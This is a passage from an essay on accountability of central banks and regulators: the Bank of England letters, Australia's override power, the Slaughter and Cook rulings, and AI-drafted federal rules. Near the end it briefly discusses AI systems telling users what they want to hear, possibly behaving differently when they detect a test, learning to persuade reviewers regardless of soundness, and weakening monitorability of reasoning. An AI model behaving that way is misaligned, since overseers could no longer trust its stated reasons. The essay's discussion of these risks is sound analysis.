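King's letter of February 2011 shows how the device works. Inflation was 4%, yet the committee was keeping Bank Rate at 0.5%. He blamed a rise in value added tax, an earlier fall in the pound and higher commodity prices, and expected inflation to climb to between 4% and 5% before falling back in 2012. It reached 5.2%, slightly above his forecast, but had fallen to 2.2% by September 2012. Outsiders could check his explanation, and it mostly held up.

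The letter also left the chancellor, George Osborne, with a decision, because he now knew that the Bank would tolerate high inflation for a time to avoid deepening unemployment. He could have rewritten the remit, or appointed members who were stricter on inflation when seats on the committee fell vacant. He supported the Bank instead, and so shared responsibility for its choice. This partly answers van 't Klooster, because an elected minister had considered a contested choice and accepted it, although Parliament did not vote on it.

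A letter carries no automatic penalty, and writing one becomes less embarrassing with repetition. King wrote more than a dozen, and chancellors have generally replied with support. The duty to write comes from the remit, not the Bank of England Act 1998, so a chancellor could drop it without new legislation.

A stronger power in the Act lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", if the Treasury thinks the public interest requires it. An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used this power.

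### Australia's power to overrule its central bank

Australian law gives the government a broader power, with no requirement of an emergency. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, describes how section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959 works when the treasurer and the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) cannot agree on policy:

1. The RBA gives the treasurer a statement on the matter in dispute.
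2. The treasurer may recommend a policy to the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, so the cabinet can still refuse.
3. The treasurer tells the RBA which policy the government has chosen and confirms that the government accepts responsibility for it.
4. The RBA carries out the policy.
5. The treasurer gives both houses of Parliament the order, the government's explanation and the RBA's statement.

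If the RBA wanted an interest rate of 5% and the government imposed 4%, voters could read both sides' reasons. If inflation then rose, the treasurer could not blame the bank. Unlike the British letter, this procedure makes politicians explain themselves as well as officials. A government would probably use it only when it was willing to defend the disagreement in public.

No government had used the override power when Morris wrote, but two have threatened to. Paul Keating threatened to use it to make the RBA raise interest rates, and says the threat worked. John Howard made a threat over bank lending. The power evidently has some effect without being used, but when a private threat is enough, Parliament receives no statement from either side.

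In 2023 the Labor government introduced a bill that would have repealed the override, as an independent review of the RBA had recommended. The case for repeal is that a central bank's commitment to low inflation is less believable if a minister can cancel it. The reforms that passed in 2024 kept the override but gave interest rate decisions to a separate board.

Morris thinks Parliament was right to keep section 11. In her view, a bank that raises rates sacrifices employment and wages to keep prices stable, which violates Tucker's condition about distribution. She would therefore leave the final decision to elected politicians. Tucker's principles do not rule this out, since section 11 is written openly into the law and any use of it has to be public.

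### Dismissal at will in *Trump v. Slaughter*

American presidents have claimed a simpler form of control, the power to dismiss officials who disagree with them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection law. The statute that created it allowed a president to remove any of its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

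On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the limit on removal was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the same limit in 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he argued, the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it, so that voters know whom to blame when things go wrong, "and whom to fire". He added that agencies protected from the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more subservient to Congress.

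Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that presidents already had plenty of influence. They often chose an agency's chair, used the budget process to shape its policies, and could remove a commissioner for misconduct. The FTC's priorities had clearly shifted from one administration to the next. Her examples are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026) that protected officials had "no meaningful check on their power". They partly support the rival explanation, because the FTC did respond to elected politicians' powers, but they also suggest that it did so without the threat of dismissal at will.

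Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed presidents would not control them. Presidents now do, and they can veto any bill that takes the powers back, so Congress may need two-thirds of both chambers to recover what it granted by simple majorities. Electoral accountability is a good thing, Gorsuch wrote, but "it cannot be the only thing". His point about the veto weakens the part of the rival explanation that relies on the threat to change the law. A British government with a majority can make that threat credibly, but a Congress that disagrees with the president is much less able to.

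### The Federal Reserve as an exception

The *Slaughter* ruling left open whether the Fed was different, a question the Supreme Court addressed the same day in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an accusation that she had named two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the Fed. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". By five votes to four, the Court refused to let the dismissal take effect while her lawsuit continued.

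Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, rejected the government's argument that the president alone decides what counts as cause. Courts can review that decision, and the threshold for cause is substantial. Whether misconduct meets it depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Cook was also entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, none of which she had received. The Court did not decide whether she had done anything wrong.

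The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads the decision as holding that the governors' protection from removal without cause is constitutional. Chief Justice Roberts justified this exception to the president's removal power by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, which had also influenced monetary policy outside presidential control. He cautioned that the ruling might not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

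The Court left Trump free to try again to remove Cook, and he did. Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook* reports that a White House letter dated 5 August gave her 21 days to respond. Her lawyers answered that there was no legal basis for removing her. In a statement carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), they said that an inadvertent error is not fraud and called the accusations an attempt to force the Fed to bend to the president's will. Cook was still voting in late October, when she dissented from the FOMC's decision.

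Under the *Cook* ruling, a president must also give reasons for removing a governor, and a court can ask whether those reasons are a pretext for installing someone more agreeable. Roberts quoted the census case, in which the Court had rejected a contrived reason, to say that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens.

### Whether removal makes agencies more answerable

In *Slaughter*, Roberts treated the threat of removal as a way to make officials answerable to the president and, through him, to voters. In *Cook*, he warned that if a Federal Reserve governor could lose her job over any alleged misstep, she would feel pressure when deciding "what to say and how to vote". He distinguished the Federal Reserve from the FTC by their history and place in the Constitution, but did not show that an FTC commissioner would feel this pressure any less.

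Suppose the FTC's staff conclude that a merger will raise prices, but the president wants it to go ahead. A commissioner who fears for her job lets it through and publishes a statement about how efficient the merged company will be. The agency has followed the elected president, so in one sense democratic control has increased. But Congress and the public can no longer learn from the statement what the agency's experts thought, and voters may not find out that the president intervened, in which case they can't blame him for it.

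Removal can also silence the people inside an agency who are best placed to object. The law allows no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners to come from one party, so the others could publish dissents that drew attention to weak reasoning. Sotomayor pointed out that a president can now get around such a rule by firing everyone from the opposing party, as Trump had done at the FTC.

Supporters of the *Slaughter* ruling can fairly answer that a protected commissioner may also write misleading reasons, perhaps to please an industry that might later employ her, and that voters cannot dismiss her. But dismissal at will is a crude remedy. A president with that power can change a decision with a phone call and has little reason to put the instruction in writing. The Australian procedure also gives elected politicians the final decision, but it leaves the experts' disagreement on the record.

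## Reason-giving duties when AI drafts the rule

An official who signs an AI-drafted rule may not know whether its reasons are good, whereas a commissioner who publishes a misleading reason to please the president at least knows that it is misleading. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not mention AI, so US courts will review AI-drafted rules under the same arbitrary-and-capricious standard as any other rule.

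### What US agencies do now

Reports about AI in rulemaking often mix plans with actual use. The table separates them:

| Agency | What the AI is for | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department | Drafting rules | A plan, plus one unpublished aviation rule, according to an employee |
| Housing department | Choosing regulations to repeal | Reported use on more than 1,000 sections |
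| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Writing repeals | Reported use |
| Treasury | Finding rules to rescind and drafting documents | A tool the department has disclosed |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Judging whether comments support a rule | Reported use |
| Transportation Department | Sorting comments by topic and sentiment | Reported use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Sorting comments | Announced, with human supervision |

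The Transportation Department has the most ambitious drafting plan. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that more than 100 of its employees had watched a demonstration of Gemini, Google's AI model, writing a proposed rule. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced seemed to lack the text of the regulation. "We want good enough," Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said, according to meeting notes. He told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could be ready for White House review in 30 days.

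Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI drafting across the government. Two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one thought the claim was mostly marketing.

SweetREX is a tool for repealing regulations. Christopher Sweet built it as an undergraduate working with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the tool, says it could pick rules to repeal, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule. Each agency would decide how much human oversight to add. *FAR from the APA*, a post by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, reports that DOGE ran the tool on the housing department's regulations. Staff there had to give written reasons for disagreeing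 with its recommendations, but apparently not for agreeing with them.

It is unclear how many repeals resulted. SweetREX was still in development in August 2025, and DOGE had hoped to rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the expected surge of rules had not reached the White House for review.

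Agencies seem to use AI more routinely to sort public comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. Agencies have little use for these classifications because, as Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains, they look to comments for substantive and technical information. An agency can't tell which objections it has to answer from the fact that 80% of commenters oppose its rule.

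Jones and Ünel point out in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments. In their view, AI mainly changes how much of this work agencies can delegate and how fast it gets done.

### AI forecasts at central banks

Central banks use AI mostly to analyse the economy. Their AI tools estimate current economic growth before official figures appear, forecast inflation, extract information from newspapers and surveys, and model the likely effects of policies. *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025), which describes these uses, drew on published research and a questionnaire sent to central banks in the Americas.

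The BIS did not list setting the interest rate among these uses, and no central bank appears to have said that it lets AI make that decision. However, the list was not exhaustive, and practice may have changed since it was published in January 2025.

An AI forecast can still influence how committee members vote. Suppose a central bank's AI model predicts inflation of 3% next year and its older model predicts 2.3%. A member who votes for a rate rise because of the higher figure should be able to say why she trusts it. If the AI model's forecasts have missed by an average of 0.4 percentage points over the past ten years and the older model's by 0.6, that is a good reason, even if nobody can trace how the AI model reached its answer. But its record doesn't justify a choice about how quickly to bring inflation back to target, because that is partly a choice about unemployment.

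### Two rulings on federal grants

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an agency may let AI write a notice-and-comment rule. The closest rulings concern grants.

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled in May 2026 against the government's cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked about each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) for ChatGPT, and he limited each answer to fewer than 120 characters. Neither he nor his DOGE colleague read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

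The cancellation letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chair. He testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate way to choose grants to cancel. When he was shown some of its rationales, he agreed that they did not make sense.

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision, none of which revealed the use of AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a fuller search. She held that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal power to make them, so her ruling doesn't settle how arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to AI. But it does make it harder for officials to blame the tool. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) stresses that she treated ChatGPT's classifications as "the Government's own for constitutional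 purposes".

In August 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper, in Washington, temporarily blocked the health department's new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), the department had cited seven articles, of which two appeared to be made up and three did not exist in the journals it named. Cooper called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and found the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious". In a passage quoted by Public Citizen, he also objected that the department had not explained its criteria.

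Cooper did not have to establish whether anyone had used AI, because a study that does not exist cannot support a policy.

### When officials test the tool

Officials are on the firmest legal ground when they make the decision themselves and use AI for a step they have tested. Agencies have used computer models for decades, and courts already require them to explain a model's assumptions and methods. The D.C. Circuit has insisted that the agency, not the computer, bear final responsibility for a policy decision.

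*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that machine learning can meet these standards even though its workings are hard to follow. It argues that the law has never demanded total transparency, and that an agency can satisfy its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Suppose a safety agency uses an algorithm to decide which factories to inspect. The agency could explain that the aim is to find violations, that the algorithm learned from past inspections, and that inspectors found violations at 30% of the factories it picked, compared with 20% of those they picked themselves.

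How a tool compares with human inspectors matters most. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* (2026), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that agencies have to validate a tool by showing that it performs as intended and achieves a justified aim. He also thinks that deliberately refusing to use a tool that had proved better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary.

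To review such a decision, a court would need to see:

- what the agency used the tool for, and why it chose that tool;
- how the tool performed on cases where officials knew the right answer;
- the prompts and outputs for the decision under review;
- what officials did with the outputs, including any they rejected.

Outsiders may have to ask for this material. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes a comment in which his organisation, Governing for Impact, asked the government's personnel office for much the same information about a proposed rule. He concedes that the APA may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI, but thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned reply to such a request.

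The right test depends on what could go wrong. Suppose 20,000 comments arrive and 50 of them raise objections that the agency must answer. A tool that finds 45 of these and wrongly flags 100 others has sorted 99.5% of the comments correctly, yet any of the five it missed could lead a court to strike down the rule. The agency would learn very little from checking a random sample of 400 comments, because on average the sample would contain only one of the 50.

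Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests testing an AI tool on past rulemakings by comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis. Staff could also check its work against a sample of new comments that they have independently judged significant. He advises agencies against using AI where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work.

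*Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation*, a workshop summary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, includes one participant's proposal to let AI sort the comments while people judge their substance. This division of labour is sensible, but people can judge only the objections that the AI passes on to them.

Goodwin and Salem think agencies may be unable to explain the AI tools they buy. Agencies usually buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial products and gives the government much the same terms as other customers. This makes buying quick but leaves agencies poorly placed to demand a model's training data or audit logs. A model that learned from racist or sexist posts online might rely on factors that Congress did not allow, without the agency knowing. Goodwin and Salem recommend that agencies instead use Part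 15, a slower procedure that lets them negotiate for this information. When the General Services Administration, which handles much government purchasing, proposed stricter AI contract terms in March 2026, technology companies objected that the terms threatened their intellectual property.

Goodwin and Salem go too far when they say that agencies generally cannot buy a model under Part 12 and also comply with the APA. An agency can usually keep its own prompts and outputs and run its own tests. For example, it could change the applicant's sex in 1,000 files and see whether the model's recommendations change. Better contract terms would matter more if the recommendations changed and a court wanted to know why, or if the supplier altered the model after the agency tested it.

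### When AI writes the justification

Officials may also choose a policy themselves and have AI write the reasons. Much of this is familiar, since staff have always drafted reasons for their superiors to sign. Jones and Ünel find nothing in the APA that categorically bars it. They expect courts to judge the published rule by whether it weighs the evidence, answers significant comments and explains the choice coherently. A rule that falls short will fail whoever wrote it. If the rule meets those standards, judges are unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless something makes them suspicious.

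This is probably a good prediction of what courts will do. But it assumes that publishing a good explanation takes some effort, and AI can produce a plausible case for almost any policy in minutes. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." He also warns that language models tend to tell users what they want to hear and will probably produce weak but presentable arguments on request.

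AI could also weaken the *Chenery* rule, which stops an agency's lawyers from adding better reasons after somebody sues. An agency could ask AI for 20 reasons before it publishes a rule and include them all. Officials would then be committed to so many reasons that the commitment would mean little.

The humanities grants seem to fit this description better than the idea that ChatGPT chose what to cut. Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to terminate, and the government kept only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden. McMahon thought it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI and supplied them to satisfy him.

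A court reviewing an AI-written justification would need evidence that officials held the stated reasons when they made the choice. Emails, earlier drafts and prompts could show this. Asking AI for the strongest case for a repeal is not improper in itself, because officials ask junior lawyers for the same thing. Asking it for a respectable reason that would hide the real one would resemble the census case, in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation. But courts seldom look behind the official record, so an agency that omits its prompts from it may never have to explain them.

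### When AI supplies both the choice and the reasons

Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. ChatGPT recommended cutting the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave plausible reasons. Coglianese says the head of the EPA could not lawfully adopt the new limit based on that answer. The agency would have to review the health evidence, consider alternatives, including keeping the existing limit, and explain why it chose 60.

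A chatbot's good track record could not replace an agency's own impact analysis. An agency can test an algorithm that picks factories to inspect, because the algorithm picks thousands of them and inspectors find out whether it was right. But the EPA sets only one national limit for ozone, and the right limit depends on judgements about real-world consequences. Coglianese concludes that officials would have to validate the chatbot's answer with roughly the same analysis they already carry out.

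But AI can write an impact analysis too. Suppose an AI system compares the costs and health effects of five ozone limits, answers every public comment and recommends 60 parts per billion, and the agency publishes all of this. The record might contain everything Coglianese asks for, even though no official had worked through it. Whether that would be lawful depends on whether the APA requires officials to do some of the reasoning or only to give a good explanation.

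Ascher and Lewis think the law can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement. The APA lets agencies act only after "consideration" of the relevant material, and the D.C. Circuit has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" of comments may breach that duty. DOGE's proposal allowed a person 12 minutes to review an AI-written plan for a repeal and 0.01 seconds to review each comment. At that rate, a person would get through 100,000 comments in less than 17 minutes, which is too fast to consider them.

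They also argue that an AI system could have a closed mind in a way that an opinionated official does not. Depending on its instructions, it might be unable to acknowledge a critic's good point or pass an idea on to someone senior. They concede that, as far as they know, nobody has ever met the demanding legal test for disqualifying an official for having a closed mind. They also accept that complete rubber-stamping may be unrealistic, since even DOGE's former general counsel has said people would still have substantial work to do.

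Jones and Ünel suggest a safer arrangement, in which AI proposes three standards, sets out the advantages and disadvantages of each, and leaves the choice to officials. The arrangement helps only if the three include the options that matter. In the seatbelt case, a choice among three kinds of automatic belt would have left out airbags.

Other lawyers would vary the scrutiny with the stakes. In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude argue that courts should look harder when Congress has given an agency broad discretion, when AI does substantive work, and when a rule affects people's rights or safety. Under their approach, a Gemini-drafted aviation safety rule would get close attention, while an AI search for facts in an agency's files would get much less. The first factor calls for closer scrutiny even though courts usually defer more to agencies with broad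 discretion. The broader the discretion, the more choices about values an agency has to make, and Congress gave those choices to officials.

Courts already struggle to find out what human officials were thinking, so they check that agencies followed a proper process. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026), Salem doubts that this will work for AI, because agencies can choose not to use AI but have no way to avoid human imperfection. Civil servants also swear an oath, and whistleblower protections and freedom of information laws encourage them to be candid. These safeguards arguably still apply to an official who signs an AI-written rule, but she cannot reveal the real reasons for a decision if she does not know them.

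Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, sees a deeper problem than reliability. His *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) argues that many official decisions need a person who engages with the arguments and can appreciate who is making them. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred. The minister had relied on a summary of the submissions, and the judges held that he had to consider the submissions himself. Presumably, relying on an AI summary would not have met that requirement either.

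American law gives Pasquale less support because, as he acknowledges, it emphasises explanation over consideration. His argument is also stronger for individual cases than for general rules. Nevada planned to have AI draft decisions on unemployment benefit appeals, which was supposed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A claimant has a fair complaint if the official deciding her appeal never thought about her evidence, but a company that objects to a rule on brake design may care only whether the agency's answer is right.

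Some critics would keep AI out of rulemaking altogether. Skerry (2026) sets out this position for Public Citizen, while recognising that the government already uses AI in rulemaking. A ban would prevent rubber-stamping, but would also stop agencies from using AI to find a good objection among 20,000 letters.

If an agency let AI supply both the choice and the reasons, a court following Ascher and Lewis would need to see which officials examined the evidence and whether they could realistically have rejected the recommendation. It would help to know how often they rejected one. If staff had accepted all of 1,000 recommendations, the tool might have been excellent, but a judge would want proof that someone had examined the evidence.

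### A reply that no official can defend

A hypothetical agency proposes to require automatic emergency brakes on delivery vans. It estimates that the brakes would prevent 40% of the 2,500 rear-end crashes these vans have each year, or 1,000 crashes. At $400,000 a crash, the benefit is $400 million a year, which is $50 million more than the brakes would cost.

An engineer submits a comment pointing out that the agency's main study tested the brakes on dry roads, while 30% of the crashes happen on wet ones. In an earlier trial on wet roads, the brakes prevented only 10% of crashes. She recalculates the average:

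*0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%*

By her figures, the brakes would prevent 775 crashes and save $310 million, so the rule would cost $40 million a year more than it saved. The agency clearly has to answer her.

An AI system drafts the reply, which thanks her for raising an important issue, states that the 40% estimate already adjusts for road surface, and describes the estimate as conservative if anything. An official finds the reply convincing and approves it that afternoon along with 300 others.

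A delivery company sues, and the judges ask where the record shows the adjustment. What happens next depends on what the agency's lawyers find:

- The adjustment is in an appendix to the study. The agency probably wins on this point, but only by luck, since nobody had checked.
- The study adjusted for speed and not for road surface. The reply contradicts the evidence, so the court can send the rule back. The lawyers may have learned that newer brakes work just as well in the wet, but the *Chenery* rule stops them from relying on this now.
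- The AI system made the adjustment itself, in calculations that nobody saved. The agency may be right, but it can't show why.

The official could have avoided all this by asking to see the page containing the adjustment. If she had not found one, the agency could have looked for better data, changed the rule, or argued that benefits it had not priced were worth another $40 million a year. She could have defended any of these choices to a court or a congressional committee.

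If properly checking each of the 301 replies takes two hours, one person working 40 hours a week will need about 15 weeks, however quickly the AI wrote them. Ascher therefore thinks the amount of AI-written text an agency uses should depend on how much its staff can check. The Transportation Department, which wants to produce rules much faster, has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

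## Whether the precedent extends to AI-heavy institutions

The official who approved 301 AI-drafted replies in one afternoon could have checked them all in 15 weeks. Some institutions may come to rely on AI so heavily that their staff could not check the work in any amount of time. The argument from precedent rests on the assumption that this would change little, because most citizens cannot follow a central bank's reasoning either.

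Whether the precedent extends to AI-heavy institutions depends largely on how much the people in charge still decide. A rate-setting committee could ask an AI system for advice and then vote, let the system set the rate unless members block it, or leave the rate to the system altogether. The committee resembles today's central banks less as its members do less.

### Whether anyone has to understand

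The philosopher John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, doubts that such government can be legitimate. "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. In one of his examples, Amazon stocks some warehouses by putting each item wherever an algorithm finds space. Workers know this is efficient but cannot find a book without the algorithm's help. Danaher fears that citizens could end up in the same position with public decisions.

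Danaher does not think human review would solve the problem. The reviewers may be unable to follow the algorithm, and if only a few experts can, citizens would be ruled by those experts instead. He grants the objection that people already defer to experts, but regards this as a compromise to overcome if possible. He thinks AI may make it worse by widening the gap between those who control large datasets and everyone else.

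That reply is essentially the argument from precedent, and it has some force. Taken strictly, Danaher's first premise would rule out the MPC, since most borrowers cannot understand its reasons. People who accept independent central banks need a weaker premise, that somebody outside the institution must understand its reasons and be free to object on the public's behalf. But if an AI system's reasoning were too complex for any economist to understand, the journalists and borrowers who rely on economists would ultimately be accepting the system's stated reasons on trust.

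Other philosophers start from Thomas Christiano's view that people must be able to see that public institutions treat them as equals. They conclude that officials who use machine learning still need reasons that connect each decision to the law and the facts of the case, and that the people affected must be able to obtain those reasons. Police may fine a driver because a camera recorded her speeding, but not because she owns a sports car and many sports car drivers speed. If police rely on a system that sorts people by statistical resemblance, they risk fining her because of the car she owns.

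This is a serious objection to using such a system to decide benefit claims. It matters less for a central bank, which sets one rate for everyone and has always relied on statistics. The objection would still allow a public body to use an opaque tool legitimately if it gave public reasons for adopting the tool and if the bodies that hear appeals did not depend on such tools themselves.

A related view is that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and not only to the person a decision affects. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether officials are using their power properly, which usually does not require knowing how the software works. For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. It unlawfully assumed that they had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. People needed to know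 that rule to see what was wrong, but they did not need to know how the system was programmed.

Citizens may have less reason to accept interest rates nobody can explain than patients have to accept drugs that work for unknown reasons. Researchers can test a drug on thousands of patients, whereas a central bank has only one economy and never learns what would have happened at a different rate. Understanding may also matter for its own sake. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope, and happens to do well, governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. Similarly, a country that prospered by following an AI system nobody understood might govern itself less than one that made the same choices and understood the reasons for them.

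*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to breaches of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. Even if that is right, the officials who adopt an algorithm do have such duties, and they cannot escape a duty to explain their decisions by handing those decisions to an algorithm.

### Stated reasons and real causes

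An AI system can produce fluent reasons that had little to do with its answer. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people can too. A loan officer may decide within seconds to approve a loan because the applicant is well dressed, then give other reasons for the decision. People are often mistaken about their own motives, and nobody can determine a judge's reasoning by examining her brain.

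Zerilli and colleagues think human explanations are still useful because they give beliefs and aims. If Mary stays home on a Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends need to know about the house, not her neurons. They argue that explanations of AI decisions should aim for the same level. They criticise a House of Lords committee for suggesting that some uses of neural networks should wait until the networks' decisions can be fully explained, since no human official could meet that standard.

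The history of central banks and agencies supports the argument that AI shouldn't be held to a higher standard of explanation than people. Wilbur Ross gave a false reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, and some of the FOMC's real discussion took place before its meetings. But Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that even if AI systems can explain themselves as well as people do, what they leave unexplained may be more dangerous. Human minds are obscure in fairly uniform ways that change slowly, so people have learned what to expect from each other. AI systems differ widely, change quickly and may find new ways to discriminate that nobody thinks to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

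Hill's point about change matters for oversight. An MPC member who serves three years casts 24 votes, which MPs can compare with her reasons. If a central bank replaced its AI system every six months, each version would make only four decisions. The bank could test a new version on past data, but the system may have learned in training how those years turned out.

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which might seem better than any transcript. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by AI safety researchers, called monitoring this reasoning a promising but imperfect way to catch intended misbehaviour, and warned that it might not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), research for the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let people monitor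 AI systems were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that developers should not make their systems more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them.

Visible reasoning is therefore useful evidence of what produced a decision, much as minutes are, but a parliament would be unwise to depend on it. Zerilli and colleagues are right that perfect transparency is too much to ask, but that does not mean a parliament should trust an AI system's stated reasons as much as those of an official it has questioned for years.

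### Rerunning a decision

AI has an advantage that could partly make up for this, because an AI system can repeat a decision thousands of times with altered facts and no memory of its earlier answer. No one can make the MPC repeat its November 2026 meeting with lower wage growth to see whether it still raises rates. The members could say how they would have voted, but they would be guessing, and they already know what they decided.

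Suppose a central bank's AI system recommends a rise and gives fast wage growth as its main reason. Auditors run it 1,000 times on each of three sets of facts:

| Facts given to the system | Runs that recommend a rise |
|---|---|
| The actual data | 920 |
| Wage growth one percentage point lower | 910 |
| House prices 5% lower | 340 |

In this invented example, house prices strongly affected the recommendation and wages made almost no difference. The published reason may still be a reasonable argument for the rise, but it does not describe what drove the recommendation. An MP could now ask why the bank was responding to house prices when its mandate is to control consumer prices. A transcript of a committee meeting could not have shown what drove the decision, because members can pick arguments to match their votes.

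To rerun a decision under changed conditions, auditors would need the version of the system that made it, along with its data and instructions. They would also have to choose realistic changes, since wage growth seldom slows while everything else stays the same. A system that detected the test might behave differently from usual. Even so, the ability to run such tests is probably the best reason to think AI could improve on the precedent.

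Comparing the conclusions of rival AI systems offers another check. If three systems each reach the wrong conclusion in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be wrong in 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. Systems from different companies may have learned from much the same text, so a government would have to measure how often they err in the same cases before it relied on their agreement.

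### Publicity without a career

An AI system has no job or later career to protect, so the discipline effect of publication on committee members does not obviously apply to it. Developers could create a substitute by training the system to produce reasons that reviewers rate highly, but it might then learn to persuade reviewers whether or not its arguments are sound.

The lack of a career could also be an advantage. An AI system has no promotion to gain by agreeing with the chair, so it might avoid the conformity of newer FOMC members, although language models have their own tendency to please their users.

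Publicity can still influence the people who supply and choose the system. A company that wants a central bank to renew its contract has a reason to fix mistakes that outsiders expose. But if it also has millions of other customers, a poor inflation forecast in one country may do it little harm. The official who chose the system has more to lose. Criticising her can do some good if she was able to question or reject its recommendation. Otherwise, she would take the blame and the next decision would be no better.

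### Whether outside readers can keep up

An AI-heavy regulator could publish 5,000 pages of reasons and revise them the next day. A trade union's economist could not read them in time alone, but an AI model could search them for weak assumptions within minutes. It could do the same for tenants who each lose too little from a rule to pay a lawyer to fight it. Groups that have never had an expert reader might get one for very little money.

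Danaher expected such personal AI assistants to disappoint. He thought companies and governments with large datasets would gain more from AI than individuals would, and that citizens would depend on whoever built their assistants. People might also defer to the assistants. He cited chess teams of people and computers, where top players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too readily.

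Access to AI is less of a problem than it was in 2016, but dependence on it may be a bigger one. If the regulator and the union use the same model, it could miss the same mistake when drafting the rule and when checking it. The union's economist also has to decide which of the model's objections to endorse. If it finds 200, she still needs to know enough to pick out the three that matter.

### What a machine-checked proof can and cannot settle

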